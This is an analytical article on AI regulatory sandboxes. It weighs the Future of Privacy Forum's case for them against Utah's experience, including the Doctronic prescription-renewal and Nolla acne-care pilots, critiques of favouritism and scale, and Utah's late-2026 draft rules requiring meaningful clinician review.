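The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) covers the subject most fully in *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, published later in 2025. Britain launched the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, for financial technology. FPF cites the Datasphere Initiative's count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, including 31 national programmes focused on AI.

FPF expects regulators to gain expertise and to spot problems early enough for legislators to act on them. It expects companies to get more legal certainty and a shorter route to market, which matters most to start-ups that cannot afford much legal advice. It expects the public to get some assurance that a product has been tested under real conditions, and wider benefits if regulators publish what they learn.

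FPF argues that sandboxes are useful for AI in particular because generative AI can give different answers to the same question, so a company may struggle to judge in advance whether its product will comply with the law. Supervised testing lets the company and the regulator find out together. FPF adds that companies are quickly expanding their use of AI and that laws differ from place to place.

The article's best example is a French test that produced specific recommendations. France's data protection authority worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The authority then recommended standard prompts telling users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters to block sensitive terms. FPF's other examples are Brazil, which launched its sandbox before passing an AI law; Kenya, which has separate programmes for communications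 and capital markets; and Singapore, where developers and outside testers evaluate products together.

FPF cites Utah as the first US state with an AI sandbox and as an example of a sandbox that led to legislation. It wrote that the laboratory's first six months of work on mental health "resulted in" HB 452. This is stronger wording than FPF used in April, although the evidence had not become stronger since then.

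FPF concludes from its five examples that sandboxes can stimulate AI development, improve consumer protection and help regulators make better policy. It gives no figures on products launched or harms avoided, and HB 452 is the only result it reports from Utah. It also lists no drawbacks for consumers, who could be harmed if a relaxed rule had been protecting them.

FPF acknowledges that a waiver from Utah does not protect a company from liability under California, federal or foreign law. This weakens FPF's point about differing laws, because a start-up selling in ten states would still have to comply with the laws of the other nine. FPF answers that regulators should cooperate and recognise one another's arrangements where they can.

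FPF compared the protection that some sandboxes offer to a safe harbor, with "a degree of legal immunity for liability or penalties". Utah's relief, however, covers only enforcement by state agencies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that patients keep all their usual rights to sue, including for malpractice.

The October report adds less. Gluck and colleagues described sandboxes as a way to balance consumer protection with helping smaller businesses manage legal risk, and noted new ones in Texas and Delaware. They dated Utah's first agreement to 2025, but the office signed it in December 2024. They also cited Utah in a box about states following the federal government's lead. The federal AI Action Plan recommended sandboxes in July 2025, sixteen months after Utah created its own.

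### Favouritism and scale

The most useful criticism comes from a supporter, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants AI to spread faster through the economy. In *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), the foundation praises the state for giving an agency broad power to waive rules, partly because established interest groups find it easier to block exemptions one at a time in the legislature. But it objects that Utah's method of making agreements with individual companies could lead to preferential treatment and scales poorly because each waiver takes so much paperwork.

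The office's procedures partly meet the first objection. It publishes its agreements and a rubric for assessing proposals, uses outside reviewers, and needs another agency's signature. The Aspen Policy Academy has also offered it a framework for standardising its evaluations, according to Government Technology's *Aspen Institute Unveils AI Transparency Suggestions for Utah*. These measures make favouritism easier to detect, but the first company to get an agreement still has an advantage, because its competitors must follow the ordinary rules until they get their own.

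The objection about scale is harder to answer. National Law Review listed three agreements from the office's first twenty months, with ElizaChat, the dental company Dentacor, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. Agreements came faster in 2026, but each still covers one company and one product. The foundation proposed moving from sandboxes, as data comes in, to waivers for any company whose product meets a set performance standard. Utah already uses performance standards to decide when a pilot can move to lighter supervision, but it would still have to agree on a standard for each use, which the foundation admitted is difficult.

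### The prescription pilots and the draft clinical rules

Doctronic's pilot is a harder test of the sandbox than ElizaChat's, and FPF's article predates the Doctronic announcement. The office signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The agreement allows Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. In the first phase, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist.

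In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot pending further discussion, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The consumer group Public Citizen made a similar objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), noting that a patient may have new side effects or overdue laboratory tests. The office met with the board, which set up a working group on AI, and the pilot continued. The office also tightened the agreement, removing two drugs from the list and requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, for Doctronic to qualify for the second phase.

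Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot was still in its first phase in November. That could be because of low volume, missed benchmarks or caution after the board's letter. After a year, the pilot had not yet tested the practice that made it controversial, an AI renewing prescriptions without prior review by a doctor.

The state expanded the programme anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) described uses ranging from prescription renewals to acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Nolla Health's acne product can diagnose patients and start treatment, but only with low-risk creams and gels. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. If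 they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it misses none of its mandatory stopping points, Nolla can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact, and later to monthly checks of a sample.

On 24 November 2026 the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft rules for clinical AI, intended for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes them in detail. The draft separates systems that wait for a clinician's decision from those that act first. Review counts as "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, so Nolla's later stages would not qualify.

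Under the office's draft, anyone who controls a system that acts before review would be open to malpractice claims as a health care provider, and no mitigation agreement could waive that liability. The draft is a better example than HB 452 of what FPF hopes sandboxes will do, because the office wrote it after supervising a clinical pilot for more than a year. However, the office describes the draft as "not set in stone".

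The draft also goes against the Foundation for American Innovation's advice. The foundation accepted company-by-company waivers for pilots but not as a long-term solution. The draft would make a mitigation agreement the only legal way to operate clinical AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output. Under current rules, those agreements last at most three years, and the sandbox ends on 1 July 2027 unless lawmakers extend it again. Even if a company's product passed every test, the legislature would still have to create a permanent route to market.
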